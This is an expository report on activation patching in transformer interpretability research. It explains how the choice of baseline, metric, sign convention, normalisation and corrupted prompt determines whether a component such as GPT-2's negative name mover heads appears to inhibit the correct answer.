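# Baseline choice and the sign of activation-patching effects when measuring inhibition

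## Activation patching and the search for components that suppress an answer

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular answer. The experimenter runs the network, replaces the output of one part with a value taken from elsewhere, lets the rest of the computation continue, and records how the answer changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out the algorithms neural networks learn. Around 2020, researchers brought it to the study of language models from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for identifying the intermediate variables through which a cause acts. Some researchers call it causal tracing or interchange intervention.

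Most patching experiments look for components that help produce the right answer. The experimenter replaces a component's activation, and if the right answer's score falls, this indicates that the component contributed to it. Sometimes the score rises instead, and researchers tend to describe the component as inhibiting or suppressing the answer. Whether the result supports that description depends on choices the experimenter made before the measurement, some of which are easy to overlook.

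### Components that add to a running sum

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. For each position in the text, the model holds a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because layers can only add to the vector, a later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

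Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, extracts information from the residual stream at each of them, and adds the weighted mix to the stream at the current position. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP layer works on each position separately, passing the vector there through a set of non-linear neurons and adding the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the heads in a layer run in parallel and independently, so an experimenter can replace one head's output without changing the outputs of the others in that layer.

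After the last layer the model normalises the sum: it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned rescaling. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the outcome into one raw score per token, the logit. In symbols,

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(x_0 + \sum_{i,j} h_{i,j} + \sum_i m_i\Big),$$

where $x_0$ is the initial encoding, $h_{i,j}$ the output of head $j$ in layer $i$, $m_i$ the output of the MLP in layer $i$, LN the normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding. Exponentiating the logits and scaling them to add up to one gives probabilities.

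Because the bracket holds a sum, every component pushes every logit up or down by some amount, and it is not unusual for a component to push the right answer down. But the contributions are not independent. The normalisation divides by the spread of the whole sum, so changing one component slightly rescales the contributions of all the others. More seriously, later heads and MLPs take the altered stream as input, so their outputs may change too. A component's direct effect on the output comes only from its own write, while its total effect also includes the resulting changes in later components.

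### One experiment in three runs

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". To find which components carry the information that the landmark is the Colosseum, the experimenter needs a second prompt that changes the landmark and as little else as possible. Here, that prompt is "The Louvre is in", with the answer "Paris". The Colosseum prompt, on which the behaviour under study occurs, is called the clean prompt, and the Louvre prompt is conventionally called the corrupted prompt.

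The experimenter also needs a metric, and a common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen rival (here, "Rome" minus "Paris"). A component that raises the logits of all cities equally does not change this difference, which is usually desirable. However, the difference alone does not show whether one logit rose or the other fell.

The experiment then goes as follows, with invented figures.

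1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The Colosseum is in". The logit difference comes out at +4, in favour of Rome.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes "The Louvre is in", and the experimenter stores the output of every component. The logit difference, still Rome minus Paris, is −4.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes "The Colosseum is in" once more. At one chosen component, say the MLP of layer 5 at the position of the landmark, the experimenter discards the output and inserts the one stored from the Louvre run. Everything before that point is as in the clean run, and everything after it recomputes from the altered stream. The logit difference is now +1.

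Switching this one output from its Colosseum value to its Louvre value lowers Rome's score by three of the eight points that separate the two unpatched runs. The experimenter repeats the third run for other layers, heads and positions to map where the substitution matters. Both prompts are in English and state where a landmark stands, so a component that responds only to those features should produce much the same output in either run, and patching it should change little. The replacement word normally has the same number of tokens as the original, so that positions in the two runs line up.

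This example used noising, which puts corrupted values into the clean run to see what breaks. Denoising instead puts clean values into the corrupted run to see what they restore. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define the three runs in the denoising form, with the Eiffel Tower as the clean landmark and the Colosseum as the corrupted one. *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of interpretability methods for non-experts, still teaches patching in much the same way. Both procedures are called activation patching, so readers of a published result have to check which one produced it.

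An experimenter can also ablate a component without using a matched second prompt. There are three common ways to do this. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a stated set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt drawn from such a set. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) lists the same three and chooses resampling as the most realistic, because zeros and averages can put the model in a state far from any it would reach by itself.

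The sum in the formula above includes a vector for every head, so ablating a head means replacing its output with another vector. The replacement is called the reference value, or baseline, and the experiment compares the component's actual output with it. A vector of zeros is also a candidate, but *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls zero an arbitrary value, because later parts of the network may have come to rely on a head's average output.

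### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on suppression comes from one small task that Wang and colleagues devised for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, few enough to test every head in turn. Researchers refer to a head by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10.

The exercise consists of sentences like this one:

> When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to

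The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. A model can solve the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and returning the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with random single-token names, places and objects. Their metric was the logit difference between the two names, which for the sentence above is Mary's logit minus John's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

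Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the cases that GPT-2 small gets wrong, reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent. This need not contradict the earlier figure, which shows only that the model scored Mary above John, not whether it scored some third word above both.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. The most important for the output are three "name mover" heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which attend from the end of the sentence to Mary and copy the name into the output. Four others, called "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject), reduce the name movers' attention to John. These four help the right answer by holding back the wrong name, so they are not suppressors of the answer in the sense used here.

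### Two heads that count against the right name

Wang and colleagues found the heads that reduce the model's preference for "Mary" by searching for heads that directly influence the model's output. For each sentence, they made a matching one with three unrelated names and no single right answer, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a bottle of milk to". Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output at the last position with its output on the matching sentence. They froze all other attention heads at their original values but let the MLP layers and normalisation respond, so the change reached the model's output without passing through other heads. They averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

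Patching most heads barely changed the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 reduced it sharply, which is how the name mover heads were found. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it sharply. Wang and colleagues called these two the negative name mover heads. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Replacing each head's output with the same head's output on a sentence about three other people widened the gap between Mary's score and John's. People often shorten this finding to "removing these heads raises the score of the right name". That summary is wrong to say the heads were removed, and the patching result alone doesn't show that Mary's score rose, because the gap would also have widened if her score had stayed the same and John's had dropped. Separate evidence makes it likely that the heads held her score down, since they tend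 to write against the names they attend to.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later supported this discovery in *Copy Suppression*. They found that head 10.7 does much the same thing across ordinary text, lowering the score of a word that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared before. They also argue that such heads are worth finding because a method that detects only helpful components will miss them and give an unfaithful explanation of the model.

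*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) extends the search to newer models, examining heads in Google's Gemma models that might suppress the original answer, such as "Red", when the prompt contains a negation. Restoring the part of one head's output that came from the answer tokens raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129, or its probability by about 14 per cent. In a Gemma model with four billion parameters, restoring five selected heads together shifted the preference between the two answers by 29.5 per cent on a normalised scale. Restoring randomly chosen heads shifted it by 12.0 per cent, so a fair part of the effect does not depend on which heads are restored.

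### A comparison between two runs

Activation patching measures the difference between two runs of a model. The model and the prompt determine the first run, but the second also depends on what the experimenter substitutes for a head's output. A result such as "head 10.7 inhibits the answer" therefore depends on that choice, unlike "head 10.7 is in layer 10", which describes the head alone.

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a head's measured effect. Suppose that a head contributes −1 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted prompt, and that no other component responds to a change in it. On the clean prompt, setting the head's output to zero raises the logit difference by 1, so the head appears to inhibit the answer. Replacing the output with its corrupted value instead lowers the logit difference by 2, so the head appears to support the answer. Both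 measurements are correct. Reading the sign directly from the head's contribution, without a second run, also depends on a baseline, because the −1 is measured relative to a head that writes nothing.

The sign of a head's effect can change in real models too. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers and repeated their search, head 10.7 had a positive effect on the logit difference. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage of training when models prefer the repeated name to the right one. In models of 160 million to a billion parameters, replacing the output of certain copying heads with an average over control prompts shifted the logit difference towards the right name by 0.18 to 0.80. By this measure those heads do harm at that stage, but the paper concludes that the harm is "not a fixed property" of them throughout training.

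*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the outcome of interventions such as activation patching depends on the replacement value, the metric and the set of prompts that supplies the reference, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". If so, a claim that a head inhibits an answer is incomplete unless the researcher also says which run was used for comparison.

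## What a positive or negative patching effect states

A short formula states the comparison exactly. Let $M(v)$ be the metric when the component's output is $v$ and the later layers recompute from it. If the component's actual output on the clean prompt is $a$ and the reference value is $r$, the effect is

$$E = M(a) - M(r).$$

When the metric is the logit difference, a positive $E$ means that the right answer has a larger lead over its rival with the component's actual output than with the reference value $r$, so the component is supportive relative to $r$. If $E$ is negative, the lead is smaller and the component is suppressive relative to $r$. In the Colosseum example, replacing one MLP output reduced the logit difference from +4 to +1, so that output had an effect of +3.

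The sign of a patching effect is relative to the metric as well as the reference value. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) set a group of attention heads to zero in a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. The model's score rose from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems but fell from 81.9 to 78.3 per cent on another set, AMC. The same heads are therefore suppressive by the AIME score and supportive by the AMC score, although the AIME rise is only four problems out of thirty and may be due to chance.

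Causal mediation analysis, the statistical method behind patching, defines effects in the same way. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl measures effects relative to a reference value of the cause. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the cause stays at its reference value but an intermediate variable, the mediator, takes the value it would have had under the new value of the cause. A contraceptive pill, for instance, may cause thrombosis directly but also reduce it indirectly by preventing pregnancies, which make thrombosis more likely. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. In GPT-2 small, they found that ten heads together matched the indirect effect of all 144. Most of the other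 heads added little, and many reduced the effect.

### The linear case

Suppose the metric responds in a straight line to the component's output over the range between $r$ and $a$. Then $M(v) = c + g\cdot v$. Here $c$ is a constant that covers the rest of the run, and $g$ is a vector recording how strongly the metric rises when the output moves in each direction. Subtracting one value from the other removes the constant:

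$$E = (c + g\cdot a) - (c + g\cdot r) = g\cdot(a - r).$$

The scalar $g\cdot a$ is what the component contributes to the logit difference on this prompt, and the scalar $g\cdot r$ is what the reference value would contribute in its place. The sign of $E$ depends only on which is larger, so a component with a negative contribution still has a positive effect if the reference's contribution is more negative.

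Only movement along $g$ contributes to the patching effect. Even if a head's output differs greatly between two prompts, patching it can have an effect near zero if the difference lies in directions that do not change the metric.

Experimenters can also use this formula to estimate effects without a separate patched run for every component. The simplest version multiplies the clean-minus-corrupted difference in an activation by the gradient of the metric on the corrupted prompt. This gradient serves as $g$. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) sets out this version before refining it. Because a real network is not linear, the gradient changes between the corrupted and clean states, and the estimate can be wrong in size or even in sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) instead takes the gradient halfway between the two states, which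 leaves an error only of third order in the size of the change. The search methods that Wu and colleagues compare then keep the connections whose scores have the largest absolute values. A connection that lowers the metric can therefore enter the circuit as easily as one that raises it, and a diagram of the circuit may not show the sign of each connection's effect.

Pearl points out that in a linear system, reversing a change exactly reverses its effect. If going from $r$ to $a$ raises the metric, going from $a$ to $r$ lowers it by the same amount, so noising and denoising give the same $E$. They can disagree in a nonlinear model, which the section on choosing which run to edit covers.

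A negative effect can also arise from how an experimenter divides up a component's output. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with a state of two numbers. Changing the prompt raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, and the metric rises by 1 for each unit of either number, so patching the whole state has an effect of +1. If the state is instead split along two perpendicular axes, one of them at 22.5 degrees to the first number's axis, patching along that one gives +1.207 and patching along the other gives −0.207. The two effects still add up to 1, but the second looks suppressive even though nothing in the system works against the answer. This happens because patching along the first slanted axis raises the second number by 0.354, although the prompts never differed in it, and patching along the other axis lowers it by the same amount.

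### One head against three reference values

In a hypothetical example where the metric responds linearly, a head contributes −1.0 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, −1.6 on average over a large set of similar prompts, and −2.5 on the corrupted prompt.

| Reference value | Calculation | Effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.0 − 0 | −1.0 | Suppressive |
| Mean over prompts | −1.0 − (−1.6) | +0.6 | Supportive |
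| Output on the corrupted prompt | −1.0 − (−2.5) | +1.5 | Supportive |

All three results are correct. The head writes against the answer on the clean prompt, but less than it usually does and much less than it does on the corrupted prompt. An experimenter who used only the corrupted prompt would list the head among the components that help, and might never look at what it writes.

Moving the head from zero to its mean output lowers the logit difference by 1.6, and moving it from the mean to its actual output raises the difference by 0.6, for a net change of −1.0. The changes add up this way even in a nonlinear model, as long as the experimenter makes every replacement in the same run, because the metric at the mean cancels in the sum. When two baselines disagree about a component, the gap between the results is the effect of swapping one baseline for the other. Here that effect is −1.6,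 which means the head's average output already works against the answer.

Conversely, a head can look like a suppressor even though it pushes towards the right answer on both prompts. For example, a head that contributes +0.5 on the clean prompt and +2.0 on the corrupted one has an effect of −1.5 when measured against the corrupted prompt.

### Three meanings of "inhibits"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "inhibits", which can make at least three different claims about a head.

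Inhibition can mean simply that the head writes against the answer. A zero baseline tests this because a head that outputs zeros writes nothing. The invented head passes this test with −1.0. The test is less reliable for a total effect, since later components may behave abnormally on an unfamiliar input. The section on replacement values covers this problem.

Another meaning is that the head writes against the answer more than usual. Testing this requires a mean baseline, and the experimenter must report which prompts were averaged, because they define "usual". A mean over sentences of the same task and a mean over ordinary web text could give the same head effects of opposite signs. The invented head fails this test, since its effect against the mean is +0.6.

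Inhibition can also mean that the head writes against the answer because of one particular feature of the prompt, such as a repeated name. The right reference is then the head's output on a corrupted prompt that lacks that feature. The invented head does not inhibit in this sense either, because the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts makes it write 1.5 less against the answer.

A head that contributes −1.0 on every prompt shows how the first meaning differs from the other two. Its effect is −1.0 against zero, but exactly 0 against both the mean and the corrupted prompt. Someone who uses only matched prompts will not find this head, however much it lowers the right answer's score. That is fine if the aim is to explain how the model reacts to the feature, but it is a problem if the aim is to list everything that lowers that score.

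The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small are an easier case. Wang and colleagues took their reference values from sentences that mention neither Mary nor John, where the heads probably contribute little to the difference between the two names, so the reference for this metric should be close to zero. The negative effect therefore supports the claims that the heads write against Mary and that they do so because of the names in the sentence. It does not support the claim that they do so more than usual, since they may well do the same on every sentence of this kind.

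### Sign conventions

Papers that use the same reference value may still subtract in opposite orders. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) describes a component's effect as the difference between the unpatched and patched logits, which matches $E$. Wang and colleagues report how patching changes the intact model, so their negative heads show up as increases. Zhang and Nanda, who use denoising, subtract the corrupted run from the patched run.

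Papers may also reverse the sign of the metric. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) negates the logit difference so that lower is better, as with a loss. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, defines the logit difference as the score of the answer to the other prompt minus the score of the original answer, and the effect as the change in that difference after patching. This reverses both the metric and the order of subtraction used here. The two reversals cancel, so a suppressive component still has a negative effect.

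| What the paper reports | Calculation | Sign for a suppressive component | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop under noising | Clean run − patched run | Negative | *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* |
| Change in logit difference under noising | Patched run − clean run | Positive | Wang and colleagues |
| Gain under denoising | Patched run − corrupted run | Negative | Zhang and Nanda |
| Change in loss, or in a negated metric, under noising | Patched run − clean run | Negative | *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* |
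| Change in a logit difference with the answers swapped, under noising | Patched run − clean run | Negative | Mueller |

A reader can work out a chart's sign convention by checking a component whose role is known. In the indirect object task, a name mover head such as 9.9 should be supportive, so its sign in the chart is the one that means "supportive".

KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, does not belong in the table because the sign of its change does not distinguish a suppressor from a helpful head. KL divergence is never negative, and when researchers measure it from the clean run's output, a fall means only that the model has moved closer to its normal behaviour. Restoring a suppressor or a helpful head can cause such a fall.

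### Effects as a share of the gap

Researchers often divide the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. In the denoising direction the result is

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the patch restored none of the difference between the two runs, and a score of 1 means that it restored all of it. Zhang and Nanda always normalise the logit difference this way, and *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies small models that predict a property of elliptic curves, uses the same formula. For noising, the equivalent score is $E$ divided by the gap between the two runs. In the Colosseum example, the MLP had an effect of 3 and the gap was 8, so its share is 37.5 per cent.

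Normalised scores can be compared across prompts on which the model is more or less confident, but they don't have to lie between 0 and 1. A suppressive component has a score below 0 when the gap is positive, and a score above 1 can be a sign of suppression elsewhere. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the states at the adjective and the verb of a film review into a run on a review of the opposite sentiment. At two layers, this moved the answer 120.3 and 121.7 per cent as far as changing the whole input did. Copying every position in a layer gives exactly 100 per cent, so adding the remaining positions must pull the answer back by about 20 percentage points.

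An effect expressed as a share of the gap can be misleading when the gap is small or negative. A head with an effect of −0.5 has a share of about −6 per cent if the gap is 8, but −500 per cent if the gap is 0.1. If the gap is −2, because the model favours the answer more on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, the share is +25 per cent and the head appears to help.

*Query Circuits* (2025) reports real cases of this kind, each from a single multiple-choice question given to a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The experiment kept a chosen set of connections and patched the rest, so the scores describe whole circuits, but the arithmetic is the same. On one question, the full model scored 0.17 on the clean prompt and 0.39 on the corrupted prompt, while the circuit scored 0.09, lower than both. The numerator and denominator were both negative, so the normalised score was 1.32, as if the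 circuit had more than restored the model's performance. On another question, the full model's two scores differed by only 0.12, and the normalised score was 2.15. The paper proposes a different score that measures how far the circuit's performance deviates from the full model's. This score is 0 for the 2.15 case and also for a third question where the old score was −1.57. It is more stable, but it doesn't distinguish overshooting from undershooting, and someone looking for suppressors needs that distinction.

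Averaging over many prompts may not help, because the result depends on whether the effects are divided by the gaps before or after averaging. Suppose a head is suppressive on two prompts, with an effect of −0.5 on each, and the gaps are 4 and −0.2. Dividing first gives shares of −12.5 and +250 per cent, which average to about +119 per cent, so the head appears strongly supportive. Averaging the effects and the gaps first gives −0.5 divided by 1.9, or about −26 per cent.

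*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that scores for the circuit Wang and colleagues had described depended on whether results were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave lower scores. Scores on single prompts ranged from below 0 to tens of thousands of per cent. The paper treats this spread as a concern about the circuit, which matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu and colleagues partly disagree, arguing that extremely poor scores on single prompts often come from how the score is defined rather than from a defect in the circuit. Both explanations can be true, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which applies to a given prompt.

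Some later work still averages the percentages. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models check arithmetic, adds connections to a circuit until the average is between 99 and 101 per cent. A few prompts with tiny gaps could determine when such a search stops.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, divide by the absolute value of the gap because, on prompts the model gets wrong, maximising the ordinary score would favour circuits that are more wrong. This keeps the sign of the raw effect, but the untouched model scores −1 instead of 1 on prompts with a negative gap, so an average across prompts mixes two scales. Their charts show 1 minus the score, so that 0 represents normal behaviour.

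Dividing by the starting value, as Vig and colleagues did, distorts the effect in a different way. Their metric was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which was about 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and 13.1 after "The man said that". The proportional change is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. A negative change can never go below −1, because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. A few prompts with large positive changes can therefore outweigh a majority with negative ones.

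Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid most of these problems by dividing the mean effect by the mean total effect and keeping only cases where the total effect is clearly above zero. This is sensible for comparing the sizes of effects, but the raw effect in logits is safer for deciding whether a component is suppressive, because it has no denominator that could reverse its sign.

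## Choosing the corrupted prompt

When the reference value comes from a second prompt, patching can only find components whose output differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that respond to political leaders in general or that make the model answer with a country.

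This selectivity is often useful. An experimenter can find where a model represents the language of "The Colosseum is in" by patching from the same sentence in Italian. To find what makes the model recall a city rather than a country, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country.

The same selectivity can hide a suppressor. Suppose a head in the indirect object task lowers the score of whichever name comes second in the sentence. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", it lowers the score of the right answer, Mary, by 1. Changing the last "John" to "Mary" makes John the right answer, but Mary still comes second, so the head still lowers Mary's score by 1. Patching the head between these two prompts therefore has no effect.

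### Corruptions of the indirect object task

Mueller writes that a corrupted prompt is usually made with the smallest change that flips the answer. For example, changing "The manager" to "The managers" changes the correct verb from "is" to "are". Heimersheim and Nanda list a wider range of corruptions for the indirect object task, some of which don't change the answer.

To show how each corruption affects a suppressor, this section uses a stylised head that subtracts 1 from the logit of whichever name the model is about to output. The metric is Mary's logit minus John's, and the patch is assumed not to change what later components do. On the clean prompt, shortened to "John and Mary … John", the head contributes −1. The table compares it with the head that lowers the second name's logit. The first five prompts come from Heimersheim and Nanda, and the last was added for this report.

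| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What the change traces | Effect of the head that lowers the model's answer | Effect of the head that lowers the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Identity and position of the indirect object | −2 | 0 |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Identity of the indirect object, but not its position | −2 | −2 |
| John and Alice … John | Alice | Where the model represents the names | −1 | −1 |
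| Alice and Mary … Alice | Mary | Where the model represents the names | 0 | 0 |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All components relevant to the task | −1 | −1 |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | Position of the indirect object, but not its identity | 0 | −2 |

The −2 in the first row combines the head's suppression of Mary on one prompt with its suppression of John on the other, so it does not show that the head suppresses Mary twice as strongly as in the fifth row, where the effect is −1. After the role swap the model is about to output "John", so the head lowers John's score and contributes +1 to the metric. The effect is therefore −1 − (+1) = −2. With three unrelated names the head affects neither Mary nor John, so the reference is 0 and the effect is −1.

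Dividing by the gap between the two runs removes this factor of two. If the model scores +4 on the clean prompt, −4 after the role swap and 0 with unrelated names, the gaps are 8 and 4, and the head's share is −25 per cent in both cases.

In the last row, the order of the names changes but the answer is still Mary. The head that lowers the model's answer contributes −1 on both prompts, so patching it has no effect, even though it suppresses the right answer both times. Patching the head also has no effect with "Alice and Mary … Alice", although this prompt belongs to the same category in Heimersheim and Nanda's list as "John and Alice … John", where patching does have an effect.

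Their list also includes prompts such as "John and Mary … Alice", in which no name occurs twice. These show whether a component depends on the repetition. They have no single right answer, so the stylised head's effect would depend on which name the model favoured.

A corrupted prompt can even make the head look supportive. Suppose the head suppresses a name more when the model predicts that name more strongly, and the model predicts Mary more strongly on a sentence with one more mention of John. If the head contributes −1.5 on that sentence, its effect is −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. This behaviour is plausible in a real model, since McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses words that earlier layers predict.

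In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) study a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, by whether a top quark started them. One of their corruptions replaced particles in a jet with particles from a sample in which half the jets came from top quarks. On average, this slightly raised the model's top-quark score for top-quark jets. The clean score minus the corrupted score was therefore negative, so a head had a negative normalised score when restoring its clean output raised the top-quark score. Someone who overlooked the sign of that difference would have called the head a suppressor.

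### Replacing a token or adding noise to it

Another method, Gaussian noise corruption, keeps the prompt's words but adds random numbers to a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. The experimenter does not have to write a matching prompt. However, a noised prompt has no right answer of its own, so the experimenter has to choose the rival token for the logit difference another way.

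Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches in GPT-2 small on 500 indirect object sentences. They corrupted only the second "John", either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise scaled to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They then restored the clean output of one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. This rule compares heads with one another and doesn't test statistical significance. It can miss a moderate suppressor because a few very large effects increase the standard deviation.

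With the logit difference as the metric, patching identified the negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, as harmful under both noise and token replacement. When Zhang and Nanda measured probability or KL divergence, head 0.10 appeared to harm the model's performance, but only under noise. Its effect on the logit difference was also negative, but too weak to count as a detection. A negative KL effect here means that restoring the head moved the model's output further from the clean run.

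This sign is probably wrong, because Wang and colleagues found that head 0.10 helps with the task. On a normal sentence, the head attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name is a repeat. Zhang and Nanda plotted the head's attention and found that this pattern largely disappeared under noise. They suggest that the head is especially vulnerable because it is in the first layer, where it reads the noised embedding directly.

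They found related damage later in the model. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on Mary. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the two names swapped, whereas noise left 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on the first "John". The near-even split is not conclusive evidence of damage, since a model working normally might also divide its attention if it could not detect which name was repeated.

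In a second, more telling experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers away from John. When the prompt was corrupted by token replacement, this recovered the whole logit difference, with a normalised score of 1.04. When it was corrupted by noise, the score reached only 0.49 and the name movers' attention did not return to normal, so something other than the missing name information was still disrupting them.

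Zhang and Nanda call their evidence that noise breaks the model's mechanisms "tentative". This evidence is a good reason to distrust the reference value for head 0.10, because the noised run does not show how the head behaves on any real sentence. But it does not explain why restoring the head's normal output made the result worse.

Noise also changed which heads looked suppressive on other tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. When Zhang and Nanda measured the logit difference, they detected no suppressive heads with token replacement but three with noise (6.1, 8.6 and 9.5). Head 6.1 appeared supportive under the same noise when they measured probability instead.

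They recommend token replacement where possible, and noise when no suitable replacement exists or the tokens don't line up. They don't claim that every result from noise is an illusion.

The choice of token to corrupt also affects which heads patching detects. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three name mover heads. They also replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names and left the second "John" unchanged. With the logit difference as the metric, this detected all three name movers, both negative name movers and no other heads.

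### Corruptions that leave the behaviour in place

A corrupted prompt may differ from the clean one without removing the behaviour under study. Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found examples of this in a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of numbers. They studied how the encoder, which reads the numbers, leads the model to predict an operator such as sine. Before searching for a circuit, they replaced the outputs of all the components under study at once, which should have stopped the model from predicting the operator.

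Without patching, sine was always among the model's top three predictions on van Breda and Acar's test formulas. When the replacement values came from a matching formula with cosine in place of sine, sine stayed in the top three 70 per cent of the time. Values averaged over formulas with less closely related operators reduced this to 24 per cent, and a fixed average over training formulas reduced it to zero. Addition stayed in the top three 99 per cent of the time after replacement with values from formulas containing other operators. Van Breda and Acar attribute this to the frequency of addition in the training data, which makes it a default prediction.

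The result for sine depends on what counts as the behaviour. After the cosine swap, sine was never the top prediction, and its normalised logit score fell from 0.70 to 0.03. Sine and cosine produce similar data, so it is not surprising that sine remained a candidate. The swap may still be a good way to find what makes the model prefer one formula to the other. But it would miss a component that lowers sine's score whenever the numbers look periodic, because that component would probably act similarly on both formulas.

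van Breda and Acar recommend checking that a swap disrupts the behaviour enough before using it, and they prefer averages for finding circuits. The next section covers the problems that averages bring.

Noise can fail in a similar way if it is too weak. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model can still recover the right completion with slightly less noise than the original factual-recall experiments used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined several possible sources of instability, including noise strength, the choice of prompts and the search method, and found that circuits varied substantially under nearly all of them.

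### Checking a prompt pair

An experimenter should run the clean and corrupted prompts without patching and record the logits of the clean prompt's correct answer and its rival. This shows whether the corruption removed the difference between the two logits, reversed it, left it unchanged or increased it. The experimenter should check each pair of prompts, because an average can hide a few pairs where the corruption increased the difference in favor of the original answer.

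*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, separates corruptions that should change the answer from those that should preserve it, such as a paraphrase or an added distraction. If a user supplies an answer-preserving pair for a method that needs a contrast, the toolkit gives a warning or stops. Answer-preserving pairs can show whether a finding holds under a superficial change of wording. But as the stylised head shows, an effect of zero on such a pair is not evidence that a head does nothing.

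The experimenter also needs to list everything else that the corruption changes. A change in the number of tokens is easy to check, but changes in content take more thought. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses two corruptions for multiple-choice questions, one that swaps the symbol of the correct option and one that swaps its content. Patching a head that suppresses a particular letter could show an effect with the first corruption but not with the second.

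*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) shows how different the results of two corruptions can be. The researchers gave a two-billion-parameter Gemma model several examples of words being capitalised. When they corrupted the relation between input and output but kept the outputs capitalised, the model tended to give wrong but capitalised words. When they corrupted the outputs themselves, it produced other kinds of token.

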